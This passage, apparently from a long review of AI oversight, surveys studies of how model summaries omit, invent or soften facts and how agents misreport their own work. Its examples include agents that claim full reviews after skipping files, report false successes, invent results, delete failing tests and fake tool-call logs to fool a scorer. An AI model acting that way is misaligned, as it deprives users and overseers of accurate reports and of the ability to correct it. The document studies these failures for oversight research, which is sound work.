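A judge who knows an agent's habits can do somewhat better on average. If 30% of the agent's "all tests pass" reports follow a deleted test, the judge can give every such report a lower score. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, show that a person who knew exactly how a model behaves, and reasoned perfectly about it, could give correct feedback on average without seeing anything. They call this case unrealistic. Feedback that is correct on average also wouldn't help a developer decide whether to accept a particular change, because the judge still couldn't tell which reports followed a deleted test.

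### Feedback on the parts and on the whole

Leike and colleagues suggested using groups of agents, or agents trained to look for mistakes, to stop errors growing from one agent to the next. *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) partly answers whether such errors have to grow, for a related arrangement in which people can judge only short pieces of work.

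Yan and Lipton use the example of a long essay, where a high-level policy decides which arguments to make and low-level policies write them out. If the essay has 20 arguments of 200 words each, a labeler only has to judge an outline of 20 points or one 200-word argument at a time, rather than all 4,000 words. They assume that feedback on pieces of this size is reliable.

Yan and Lipton show that when labelers give numerical scores, feedback on the low-level pieces is enough to train both levels. They measure error as regret, the model's total shortfall from the best available policy over all its attempts. The overall regret is at most roughly the sum of the regrets on the pieces, plus a term that grows with the square root of the number of attempts. So errors add up rather than multiply, which makes a large difference in a long chain, where an error that grew by a tenth at each of 20 steps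 would end up almost seven times as large.

To get this result, they add a large bonus for completing each piece in the state the plan called for. Without it, a low-level policy could score well with an eloquent paragraph that left the next argument nothing to build on. They also assume that every goal is achievable, and the trained model can only be as good as the goals it receives.

Comparisons are less informative than scores. If a labeler picks the better of two versions of argument one, and then the better of two versions of argument two, the developer still doesn't know which argument is worth including. Yan and Lipton prove that no amount of this low-level feedback is enough in general. Labelers may also have to compare whole outlines, which requires some idea of how well the model will write out each point.

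Yan and Lipton consider two ways to do this. Labelers can imagine that the model carries out every point perfectly, which is easy but biases their judgments while the model still makes mistakes. Or they can judge the outline by how well the model currently writes, which removes the bias but requires them to keep track of the model's progress. Halving the part of the error that comes from low-level training takes about 4 times as many low-level comparisons if labelers know the model's current performance, and about 16 times as many if they imagine perfect execution.

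The labelers in the book experiment had to treat the lower-level summaries as true, which is somewhat like imagining perfect execution. In Yan and Lipton's theory, the bias this causes shrinks as the lower level improves. That gives some support to training the lower levels well before moving up, as Wu and colleagues tried to do, but the comparison is loose because the labelers compared finished summaries rather than outlines.

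The theory assumes that the feedback on each piece is reliable, so it doesn't cover masked errors. That assumption fails above the bottom of the book tree, so the result that errors only add up doesn't apply there. Yan and Lipton suggest that AI assistance could tell labelers how well the model currently handles each piece, and leave the details to future research. If that assistance consisted of summaries, labelers would learn about the model's mistakes only when the summaries revealed them.

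## What model summaries omit, invent and soften

A summary can mislead a judge by omitting something the judge needed, inventing something the record doesn't support, or softening something, which means keeping the topic but changing how serious or certain it seems. Suppose the office worker's lease charges a tenant two months' rent for leaving without written notice. If the chatbot's digest leaves out the charge, that is an omission. If it adds a requirement that the landlord consent to the tenant leaving, that is an invention. If it reduces the charge to "a fee may apply", that is softening, and the worker has little reason to look it up.

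### Failures in deployed summaries

In medicine, AI scribes draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report a census of three commercial scribes run on the same 142 consultations. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one verified failure, or 24.8% excluding invented identity details and dates, which a real patient record would have filled in. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Two of the three scribes also described physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations.

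Omission seems to be the most common failure. Fox and colleagues cite three audits, done by people, in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) also describes omission as the most common failure in model summaries of patient records.

Notes written by clinicians have errors too. When Fox and colleagues compared 98 of them with transcripts of the same consultations, every note had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 per note in one public collection and 7.1 in another. The test was strict, since a clinician may leave out a fact for good reason. The researchers also checked the scribes differently, so the two sets of figures can't show whether scribes do better or worse than clinicians.

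These rates don't show how many errors the notes would mask, because the census didn't measure how often a bad note coincided with, say, a bad prescription for the same patient.

Scores for factual consistency cover even less of the problem, because they measure how often models invent information but not how often they omit it. The company Vectara, for example, runs a leaderboard that ranks models by how often they hallucinate when they summarize articles.

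### Why omissions are hardest to see

A reader can check a false statement against the source, but an omission leaves no text in the summary to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. The office worker can't tell from the digest that the lease includes the charge, because a lease without it could produce the same digest.

Any check for omissions therefore has to start from the source. Karkehabadi and colleagues replace one fact in the source with an alternative of the same type and leave the summary unchanged. In the lease, they might change the charge from two months' rent to four. They then measure how much this changes the probability that a model assigns to the summary. The probability should change more if the summary covers the charge than if it omits it.

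Model judges often miss omissions even when they have the source. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error. In 298 pairs, they removed a fact from one note, and in the other 202 they added or altered something. They gave the notes and source transcripts to eight designs of model judge and measured how often each scored the flawed note below the one without the error. The judges did so at rates of 0.79 to 0.94 for additions and alterations, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where guessing would give 0.5.

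The researchers think the question "is anything missing?" fails because it gives a model nothing specific to check. They tried changing the wording, taking votes and optimizing the prompt automatically, but none of these produced a usable detector. They got better results by having the model list the facts established in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of their two versions of this method still caught only about 37% of the flawed notes, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%.

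People may have less trouble noticing omissions, at least in their own field. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as they caught factual errors. A physician knows roughly what a note about chest pain should contain, so a missing heart history may stand out. A rater who hasn't read a novel has no such expectations about its plot.

Omissions are also hard to define, because every summary leaves out most of its source. Two frontier models that graded the importance of the same medical details agreed little more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.66 when a different pair of models graded a different set of details using a written rubric. If a developer's only instruction is to keep what is important, the content of the summary depends heavily on how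 the model judges importance.

### Gaps in book summaries

An older study of whole books shows which omissions a reader can notice without the source. In *BOOOOKSCORE*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 summarize 100 recently published books. The books averaged 190,000 tokens and GPT-4 could read only about 8,000 at once, so the researchers split each book into chunks and summarized it in two ways. The first method merged chunk summaries in a tree, much as in the 2021 experiment but without extra training. The second kept one running summary, which GPT-4 updated after each chunk and compressed when it grew too long.

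Four annotators with proofreading experience read the summaries, without the books, and marked whatever confused them. They found 353 problems in the merged summaries and 840 in the running ones. The researchers sorted these into eight types, and omissions were the most common with both methods. For example, one summary had "a mysterious man" introducing the hero to a set of beliefs, and the annotator wanted to know who he was. Combining chunks could also leave contradictions. In one summary the hero marries his brother to a woman who, as far as the annotator could tell, was their mother.

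The annotators could notice an omission only if it left a gap in the story. If GPT-4 had dropped the mysterious man entirely, nobody would have asked about him, and the summary would have seemed more coherent. A summary may therefore read smoothly because it left out whatever was hard to fit in. The running summaries had more than twice as many marked problems, but they were also more detailed. Chang and colleagues measured coherence and didn't systematically test whether the summaries matched the books, because the books' length made that difficult.

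### Inventions that an agent acts on

AI agents also summarize their own history. When a long task fills the context window, the model writes a summary of its progress, the software drops most of the earlier log, and the agent continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Often no person reads the summary, and the agent treats whatever it contains as its own notes.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces what went wrong in 44 failed agent runs. In one, the agent's summary included "Jennifer Powell: $531.00", which didn't match the transactions it had retrieved, and the agent used this figure in its final sum. Anyone checking that sum against the summary would have found that they agreed. In another run, the summary added a reminder to report a transaction, so the agent submitted an answer to a task that expected none. Because the researchers picked only failed runs,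 the cases don't show how often summaries contain such inventions.

Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gives rates for one kind of invention, false statements about what an agent may do. The tasks were artificial jobs in record-keeping, reporting and coding. Each came with a ledger of which actions the agent could take freely, which needed approval and which were forbidden. After compaction, an automatic filter picked out suspicious summaries, and two AI readers compared them with the ledger and the log. These are the shares of summaries, on tasks that Chu hadn't used for development, in which both readers confirmed an error:

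| Model | Summaries | Restriction that didn't exist | Permission that didn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 2.4% | 1.3% |

The true rates are probably higher. The AI readers never saw summaries that the filter had passed, and when Chu checked 60 items from an earlier round by hand, he found 12 apparent errors that the readers hadn't confirmed. But both models are small, and larger ones may behave differently. Chu also cites an OpenAI report on compaction summaries written during training. OpenAI flagged instructions to hide failures or make up missing data in 2.15% of the summaries from one model and 0.27% of those from another.

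Even a rare invented claim can matter if the agent acts on it. In one task, Ben Mehta approved a change of name and withdrew his approval two steps later. The agent's summary described him as approving the change on one condition. Chu restarted the agent from this summary four times, and it made the change twice. It never made the change when neutral filler replaced the false sentence. This case is also an omission, because leaving out the withdrawal made the summary false.

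Across two sets of such restarts, removing false permissions lowered the number of runs with unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 out of 120. Chu combined these sets after seeing the results, and in a later set the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 out of 48. False restrictions seemed to matter less. In a test Chu planned in advance, agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summaries and in 119 with the false restrictions removed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

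### When the topic stays but its force changes

Softening a warning makes it sound less serious, while softening a caveat makes the claim it qualifies sound more certain. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original scientific abstracts and articles to study how models treat the limits that researchers put on their conclusions.

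The researchers checked whether models turned a finding about particular patients into a claim about patients in general, a past-tense result into a present-tense fact, or a description into a recommendation. In one trial, young people with type 2 diabetes who took either of two weekly doses of dulaglutide had better blood sugar control over 26 weeks than those who took a placebo. In its summary, LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Someone checking a patient leaflet against that summary could approve a claim of safety that wasn't in the trial's conclusion.

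The researchers tested the newer models on 100 medical abstracts. The table gives the share of summaries that introduced a broader claim when the abstract had none, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an added instruction to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
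| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries by three of the models with experts' summaries of the same 100 medical articles, written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of finding a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which didn't differ significantly from the articles on this measure. But these experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have made broad claims more often.

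The percentages in the table include some mild changes, such as changing "was associated with" to "is associated with", and the researchers didn't check whether the broader claims were true. They collected the summaries in March 2025 or earlier, and developers have released many newer models since. The large differences between models of the same period are probably more informative than any single rate.

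A model judging work from a summary can also soften a warning. In a small, unreviewed pilot from 2026, a status report described a successful move to a new database and mentioned that the nightly backup still pointed at the old one. A model that read a summary of the report called the problem low urgency as long as the old database kept running, although nothing was backing up the current data. This happened on only one of the pilot's six reports, so it is only an illustration of why it isn't enough to check that a summary mentions backups.

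### How the instruction shapes what survives

The same pilot compared two instructions for summarizing reports that each contained one serious problem that wasn't the main point. The models often left the problem out when asked only to summarize, but nearly always kept it when also asked to note anything that needed attention, even in summaries of the same length. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the pilot used only six short reports, all written for the test. Still, the plain instruction plausibly favours the main point, since a summary of a successful migration, for example, is supposed to be mainly about the migration.

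In the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim overall, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. They suggest that the instruction may backfire in the same way as telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. The instruction may also fail because it doesn't specify which details to keep. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers have models report scientific results in the past tense. Where users can control the randomness of a model's word choice, setting it to zero lowered the odds of a broad claim by 76% compared with a typical setting.

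Chu made invented restrictions less common by changing one sentence in the agents' general instructions, not in the instruction for the summary. The original sentence was "Some actions need approval." Many of the invented restrictions appeared after the agent had wrongly reasoned, earlier in the task, that an ordinary action needed approval, so a better instruction for summarizing might not have prevented them. Chu replaced the sentence with one explaining where approval requirements come from. On tasks not used in development, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. The agents still asked for necessary approvals about as often as before.

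The developer can also decide in advance what a summary should leave out. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that helps people find unusual behavior in large collections of agent logs. A model reduces each action to two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for why it seems to have done it. The model is instructed to discard file names, library names and the content of successful output. For example, if an agent prints lines 360 to 380 of a file, the first line should be "Read a range of lines from a source file" and the second should be about inspecting the surrounding logic.

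The researchers discard these details so that similar actions in different projects get similar summaries. But the prompt requires the model to "never describe a failed action as if it succeeded." The tool then places the summaries on a map and highlights actions that are more common in one group of runs than in others. A person can click on any point to read the original action.

These summaries wouldn't show whether an agent had opened the payroll file, because the prompt removes the file's name. The line about the agent's motive is also a guess. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking through a project's history to find the official solution to its task, the model called this "a routine investigation step". It recognized the problem only after they described the trick. A summarizer could make the same mistake, but Hodoscope doesn't depend on the guess being right,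 because fifty innocent-sounding summaries of the same unusual action will still form a cluster on the map.

### When summaries help the judge

Summaries can also make errors easier to catch. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful jobs on an isolated computer, such as disabling a firewall or stealing passwords, and used other models to monitor them. The monitors caught about 77% of the harmful jobs on average when they could read both the agent's actions and its reasoning.

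The researchers then tried a method that Anthropic had proposed, in which a model summarizes each interaction and then combines the summaries into a report on the whole pattern of use. This improved detection by up to 13%, and the stronger of the two monitors improved more. One reason may be that single steps often look harmless. Copying a folder of photos could be part of a backup, and it becomes suspicious only when a monitor connects it with an instruction to copy the photos secretly and upload them later.

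Tian and colleagues tested the summaries on only one agent. They also reported just the share of harmful jobs that the monitors flagged, so a monitor that flagged every job would have scored 100%. Without a false alarm rate, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from telling harmful jobs from harmless ones more accurately and how much came from flagging more jobs overall.

Models also make mistakes when they read the full log instead of a summary. They miss more dangerous actions in very long logs than in short ones.

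Zhong and colleagues tested Hodoscope with and without their two-line summaries. In one test, about 2% of an agent's actions were lookups of the official fixes for its coding tasks in the project history. With summaries, a reviewer following the tool's suggested order would reach the first confirmed case after about 3 actions. With the raw text, it would take about 31, no better than picking actions at random. The gains were smaller in the other two tests, from 3 actions to 1 and from 8 to 4. The summaries only had to lead the reviewer to the right place in the log, because the reviewer then judged the original action.

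## When an agent reports on its own work

After an agent has worked for hours, its user usually sees a closing report, perhaps a test score, and a log too long to read. Few users have a map of the log to click through. Suppose someone asks an agent whether a payments service is ready for release. The agent plans to read forty files, reads twenty-five, and reports that it has reviewed the code. It quotes an error rate that appears in none of the files. It also skips the security tests because they are slow, and leaves them out of the report.

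After compaction, the agent also has to describe its early steps from its own summary of them, so it can repeat an invented figure, such as the $531.00 for Jennifer Powell, in its closing report.

The log still shows which files the agent opened and which commands it ran, so researchers can compare the report with what happened. Several groups did this in 2026.

### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five reviewing jobs, such as auditing a billing service for security problems or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. The agents were asked in their prompts to report how they had scoped their reviews. The files for each job fit within every model's context window, so length alone doesn't explain why an agent would skip some.

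The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A model judge then compared what the agent delivered with the list of files it had touched. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have covered everything. In another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap, and it admitted that the review was incomplete in only 19.6%.

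The agents misled their readers in different ways. These are the numbers for five of the models, each with 100 runs:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Didn't disclose it | Claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

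About three quarters of Grok-4.6's incomplete reviews were misleading, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5. Grok-4.6 made 8 false claims, but it also left the gap undisclosed 54 times. Someone who checked only for false statements would miss those omissions and rate it the most honest of the five.

The unread files mattered because they contained planted defects. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The misses and the false claims both result from not reading the files, but a false claim also removes the warning that would have prompted a person to look again.

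Across all runs, agents missed planted defects 1,702 times. In 58% of these cases, the review was incomplete and the agent either claimed full coverage or didn't disclose the gap. The agent admitted that its review was incomplete in only 22%. The rest came from runs that had touched every file, so even a true statement about coverage can reassure a reader too much. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines.

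An agent can also hand parts of a job to subagents, which are copies of itself or other models that do the work and report back. The main agent's final report is then partly a summary of summaries. In 1,200 additional runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them led to more complete reviews, but when a review was still incomplete, the agents failed to disclose the gap 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this rate was higher with subagents than without. Perhaps the main agent accepted its subagents' reports without checking them.

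Developers have noticed similar behavior. Smyth and colleagues cite several system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and acknowledges in its card for Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it found in coding work. The researchers also cite an analysis of 20,574 coding-agent sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of misalignment episodes. This is a share of the problems found, so it doesn't show how many sessions ended with a false report.

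The 67.9% isn't an everyday rate either. It comes from only five jobs, which the researchers designed to demand thorough reading because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. They refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

### Tasks reported as done

An airline customer asks an agent to change a booking. The agent replies that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the airline's database has no record of this. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls such a claim false success and looked for examples in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a public benchmark that checks the system's final state after each task.

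Agents failed 1,730 of the tasks. In the airline and retail tasks, nearly half of the failures ended with a false claim of success. Agents usually succeeded, so these false claims occurred in about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations. Advani identified the claims by searching the agents' last messages for phrases typical of success or failure, and the results matched human labels in 91.5% of 200 cases.

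GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in its reasoning it tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

False success made up only 3% of failures in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the system's state independently. A customer who can see that the phone still has no signal is unlikely to believe an agent that says it has fixed the problem. Giving users a way to check may therefore help, but telecom was the only domain of this kind, and it may differ from the others in other ways.

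Reading the whole conversation helped AI judges surprisingly little. Advani asked five models to distinguish false successes from real ones and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best result was 0.64. Four of the five judges did better when Advani removed the agent's closing message, though some of the gains were tiny. A confident closing message may therefore make such judges less accurate.

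A simple classifier based on which words and phrases appeared in a conversation did much better. When it flagged a tenth of the conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best model judge caught 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and its performance dropped when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It also relies on patterns that an agent could change. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest failure messages in a confident style changed the verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases for both the classifier and the model judges.

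Advani found the same problem in AppWorld, a benchmark where coding agents manage things like email and payments and can record "success" or "fail" when they finish. The agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded verdict. The models were old, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The figure excludes types of agent that recorded success every time they finished, since their verdicts couldn't distinguish success from failure.

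### Research reports and the files behind them

Research projects rarely have a test as simple as checking a database for a refund. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, built 100 tasks from scientific papers and gave each one to eight combinations of model and agent software. The agent received a description of what was known and what remained unexplained, then had to plan a study, search the literature, run the analysis, write a report and review its own report. The 800 runs averaged 92 steps.

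Many of the failures were "invisible in the report alone", so the researchers had an agent judge the runs. It could open the code, logs and data, and had to support every criticism with evidence such as a line number, a file name or an exact value. On 50 runs that human experts had also labeled, the agent found 80.7% of the failures the experts found. A model that saw only the transcript, in a single call, found 63.5%.

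Here are some of the failures that matter most to someone reading the report:

| What the judge found | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent noticed a serious flaw but didn't fix it | 82.5% |
| It exaggerated its findings or hid negative results | 78.1% |
| The conclusions didn't follow from the experiments | 77.5% |
| The code differed from the method the agent described | 72.1% |
| The report left out a critical limitation | 62.2% |
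| The report made claims with no basis in the code or logs | 60.5% |

Fei and colleagues conclude that agents often write up the work they meant to do rather than the work they did. The agent creates both the report and the files that contradict it, usually in the same folder. Inventing results was less common and varied more between models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each made up results in 3 of their 100 runs, while qwen3.7-max did so in 36. A better model may therefore invent far fewer results and still describe a method that its code doesn't follow.

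These percentages are probably less exact than they look, and harder to assess than the individual cases. The judge found an average of almost 16 kinds of failure per run. It had to discuss every stage of the research, and a quality checker sent back analyses that lacked depth or evidence, which might have led it to find fault with acceptable work. The researchers also didn't publish how well the judge agreed with the experts on each kind of failure.

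In one run, an agent compared the sustainability ratings that different agencies give to the same companies. It cited a Volkswagen web page as its primary source for six ratings, and those ratings produced the largest disagreement in its data. According to the log, the agent never opened that page. It had tried and failed to open other Volkswagen addresses. A reader of the report would see an ordinary citation with a plausible address.

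Another agent studied ways to forecast the energy use of heating and cooling systems. It found that a simple model had a 22.4% lower error than a neural network, but the network had learned so little that it did only slightly better than predicting the average every time. In the review section of its report, the agent wrote that the comparison was almost certainly broken and that the main finding was "uninterpretable". But it didn't retrain the network, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

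A manager who follows several projects through abstracts and scores would come away with the wrong result, even though the agent had recorded the problem. Nothing required the agent to revise the abstract after its review. Fei and colleagues suggest that the software could reject such a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. This would help only with problems the agent has written down.

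### Figures that contradict the records

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) checked the figures in documents that agents wrote, the sort of figures that later appear in closing reports. They created folders of records for four public services, such as a city's budget round and a hospital's staffing plan, and had ten models, mostly small or older, work in them. Because they had created the records, they could check the budget figures and counts directly, without asking anyone to rate how convincing a document was.

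With open-ended prompts such as "Do what you want", the agents wrote a file in 17% of 1,800 runs. The file contradicted the records in about 8% of those runs, or 1.4% of all runs.

The researchers later tried a prompt closer to what an office worker might type, telling the agent to look at the files and see what needed doing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a contradicting file in 35% of its 60 runs. None of the other nine models did, but five of them wrote no files at all. Sonnet 4.5 was also by far the most likely to work on the actual problems in the records, such as pending reviews and gaps in the data. Counting only errors therefore makes an idle agent look reliable, and people may most need to check the documents of the agent they find most useful.

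The models behaved differently when the prompt asked for a short text file summarizing the files in the folder. They produced something in 86% of runs but opened the main records in only 50%. Some of the summaries may have been accurate anyway, because an agent can list the files in a folder without opening them. But a person who receives such a summary would probably assume the agent had read the files.

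### Honest mistakes and deliberate misreporting

An agent's report can be wrong because of an honest mistake, such as losing count of the files or misreading a test result. The agent misreports deliberately when it tries to influence the reader with a claim it has reason to think is false. Both mislead the reader, but the remedies differ. Telling an agent to compare its report with the log might fix a mistake, but an agent that is trying to mislead could ignore the instruction or falsely claim to have followed it.

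These studies mostly can't distinguish intentional from unintentional misreporting. Smyth and colleagues chose a definition that doesn't depend on intent, under which a report overclaims if evidence in the agent's own context contradicts it. Kozachek and Srivastava make no claims about intent. Fei and colleagues use a single category for agents that omit limitations "deliberately or carelessly".

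Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. This counts against the innocent explanation that agents simply lose count of what they have read. If that were the cause, they should claim full coverage mostly when they had missed only a file or two.

That still doesn't show that the agent meant to deceive. An agent might end a review by saying that it covered everything because reviews usually end that way, without checking whether it did. Training could encourage this habit by rewarding reports that look complete. Such an agent wouldn't be trying to hide its actual coverage, but it wouldn't be mistaken about it in the ordinary sense either.

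The heating study is similarly ambiguous. The agent had the information, because it wrote that its result was uninterpretable. But it put this in the same document as the claim, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide it. In another run that Fei and colleagues describe, the agent had to search for a design that reduced errors in a quantum computer. It submitted a program that returned a stored answer by default and ran the real search only if someone changed a setting. A person who saw only the program's score would think that the search had just produced the answer. Yet a comment in the code explained how the program worked.

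The clearest sign of deliberate misreporting comes from a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which investigated and found that agents expected the scorer to inspect their logs and tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Faking a log entry takes extra work and has little purpose except to mislead its reader. These agents were in an unusual situation, though, so their behavior does little to explain why an ordinary coding agent claims to have read a file it never opened.

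An experiment could better separate the explanations. Researchers could take a finished run and ask the agent for a closing report several times, sometimes telling it that the reader will compare the report with the log. If the false claims stayed the same, the agent probably wasn't adjusting them to the risk of being caught. If they disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because the warning might also make a careless agent check its work.

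### Building the report from the log

Instead of asking the agent what it did, a developer can have separate software build the report from the log. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, describe a method for doing this:

1. A model splits the user's request into separate requirements.
2. For each step in the log, a model proposes which requirements the agent now treats as settled and what evidence there is for each. Every proposal has to point to a particular entry in the log.
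3. An ordinary program discards proposals with missing or unsuitable pointers. It then compares what the agent treated as settled with the evidence and labels any mismatch.
4. A model turns this structured report into a short narrative, without adding anything from outside it.

The method separates evidence from tools from what the agent wrote. For example, a coding agent's note that the tests passed would count as internal evidence, and the test output would count as external evidence. If the log contained neither and the agent moved on as if the tests had passed, the program would label the requirement "ungrounded". A reader could then follow the pointers instead of searching the whole log.

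Vineis and colleagues tested the method on logs from three agents that answered questions using tools such as web search. Human annotators built structured reports for 32 of the logs, and the researchers measured how much of each report the method reproduced. The average score, out of 1, was 0.90 for one agent, 0.84 for another and 0.64 for the third, whose published logs didn't show explicit calls to outside tools. When the researchers asked the same underlying model to fill in the whole report with a single prompt, it scored only 0.075 on the first agent's logs.

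That gap probably overstates the difference in how well the two methods captured what happened. The score counted any discrepancy as an error, including a reference to the wrong evidence, and the annotators followed the researchers' own scheme. A model could interpret the log fairly accurately and still fill in such a detailed form badly.

The ratings of the narratives are more relevant to a person who just wants to know what the agent did. Human evaluators rated the narratives built from the structured reports as more faithful, more complete and better overall than those a model wrote directly from the log. Ratings from a model judge showed the same pattern. The human evaluation covered only 89 narratives, all about question-answering tasks, so it's unclear how well the method would work on a day of coding.

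The simpler approach, asking a model to explain the log directly, also produced no narrative for 18.1% of the 548 logs, even with up to 20 attempts per log. This was partly because some logs were too long for the model to read. The full method produced a narrative for every log.

A report built this way can still mislead. Vineis and colleagues don't try to establish whether the agent's final answer is correct. In their tests, the requirements came only from the user's request, so skipping security tests wouldn't have produced a label if nobody had asked for them. The log also has to be genuine. If an agent can write to its own log, a faked test result would count as external evidence, and the tests would appear as passed in the narrative.

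## What training on summary-based judgments teaches a model

When raters see only a summary, RLHF rewards the model for how its work looks in that summary. If one agent runs the security tests and another skips them, but their closing summaries match, both get the same rating, and training does nothing to discourage skipping the tests.

Over many rounds, training on these judgments changes the mix of errors a model makes. The judge gives lower ratings for errors that are visible in the summary, so the model makes fewer of them. Errors that the summary hides never lower a rating, and they can become more common if hiding an error earns a good rating more reliably than avoiding it.

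### A failing test and two choices

Suppose a coding agent finds a failing test. It can try to fix the bug, which works 60% of the time, or delete the test. The judge reads only the final report and gives 10 points for "All tests pass" and 2 points for an honest statement that a test still fails.

| | Try to fix the bug | Delete the test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reporting "All tests pass" | 60% | 100% |
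| Average rating | 6.8 | 10 |
| Chance that the bug is gone | 60% | 0% |

If β is the weight of the usual penalty for drifting away from the model's earlier behavior, the behavior with the best total score satisfies

final odds of deleting = starting odds × exp((10 − 6.8) / β)

If the agent starts out deleting the test 5% of the time, perhaps because some tests look out of date, training to this optimum raises the rate to 56% with β = 1 and to 97% with β = 0.5. Training makes deletion more common because it earns more points, whether or not the agent wants to deceive anyone or even knows there is a judge.

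Deleting the test still earns more than trying to fix the bug when the judge is more suspicious. If "All tests pass" earns only 6 points, deleting the test earns 6 and trying to fix the bug earns 4.4 on average. This holds as long as the judge scores "All tests pass" above an admitted failure.

Making the agent more skilled helps more. If the fix works 95% of the time, the gap in ratings shrinks to 0.4 points, and with β = 1 the share of deleted tests rises only from 5% to about 7%. The pressure to hide failures is therefore greatest on tasks the agent finds hard. The judge could also give the agent 10 points for admitting failure, but then giving up would earn as much as fixing the bug.

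When people judge an output against an AI-written summary of its source, training rewards the output for agreeing with the summary, even where the summary is wrong. If the model that wrote the summary were also rewarded for the output, it could learn to write summaries that are easy to agree with. Wu and colleagues avoided this in the book experiment by passing no reward between levels.

### When raters see only part of what happened

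Lang and colleagues give a general theory of this problem. In their model, a person sees a log rather than everything the agent did, and estimates how likely each possible history is. The person then values the log at the average value of those histories, weighted by their estimated likelihood. Standard RLHF treats the resulting choices as if the person had seen everything, so it trains the agent to maximize how good its behavior looks.

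In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The agent can add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log. If CUDA is missing from the log, the judge can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. These are the values when the judge considers both equally likely:

| What the agent did | What the log shows | True value | Value to the judge |
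|---|---|---|---|
| Installed both | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| Failed to install CUDA | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
| Failed to install CUDA and hid the error | One success | −5 | −2 |
| Stopped after the driver | One success | 1 | −2 |

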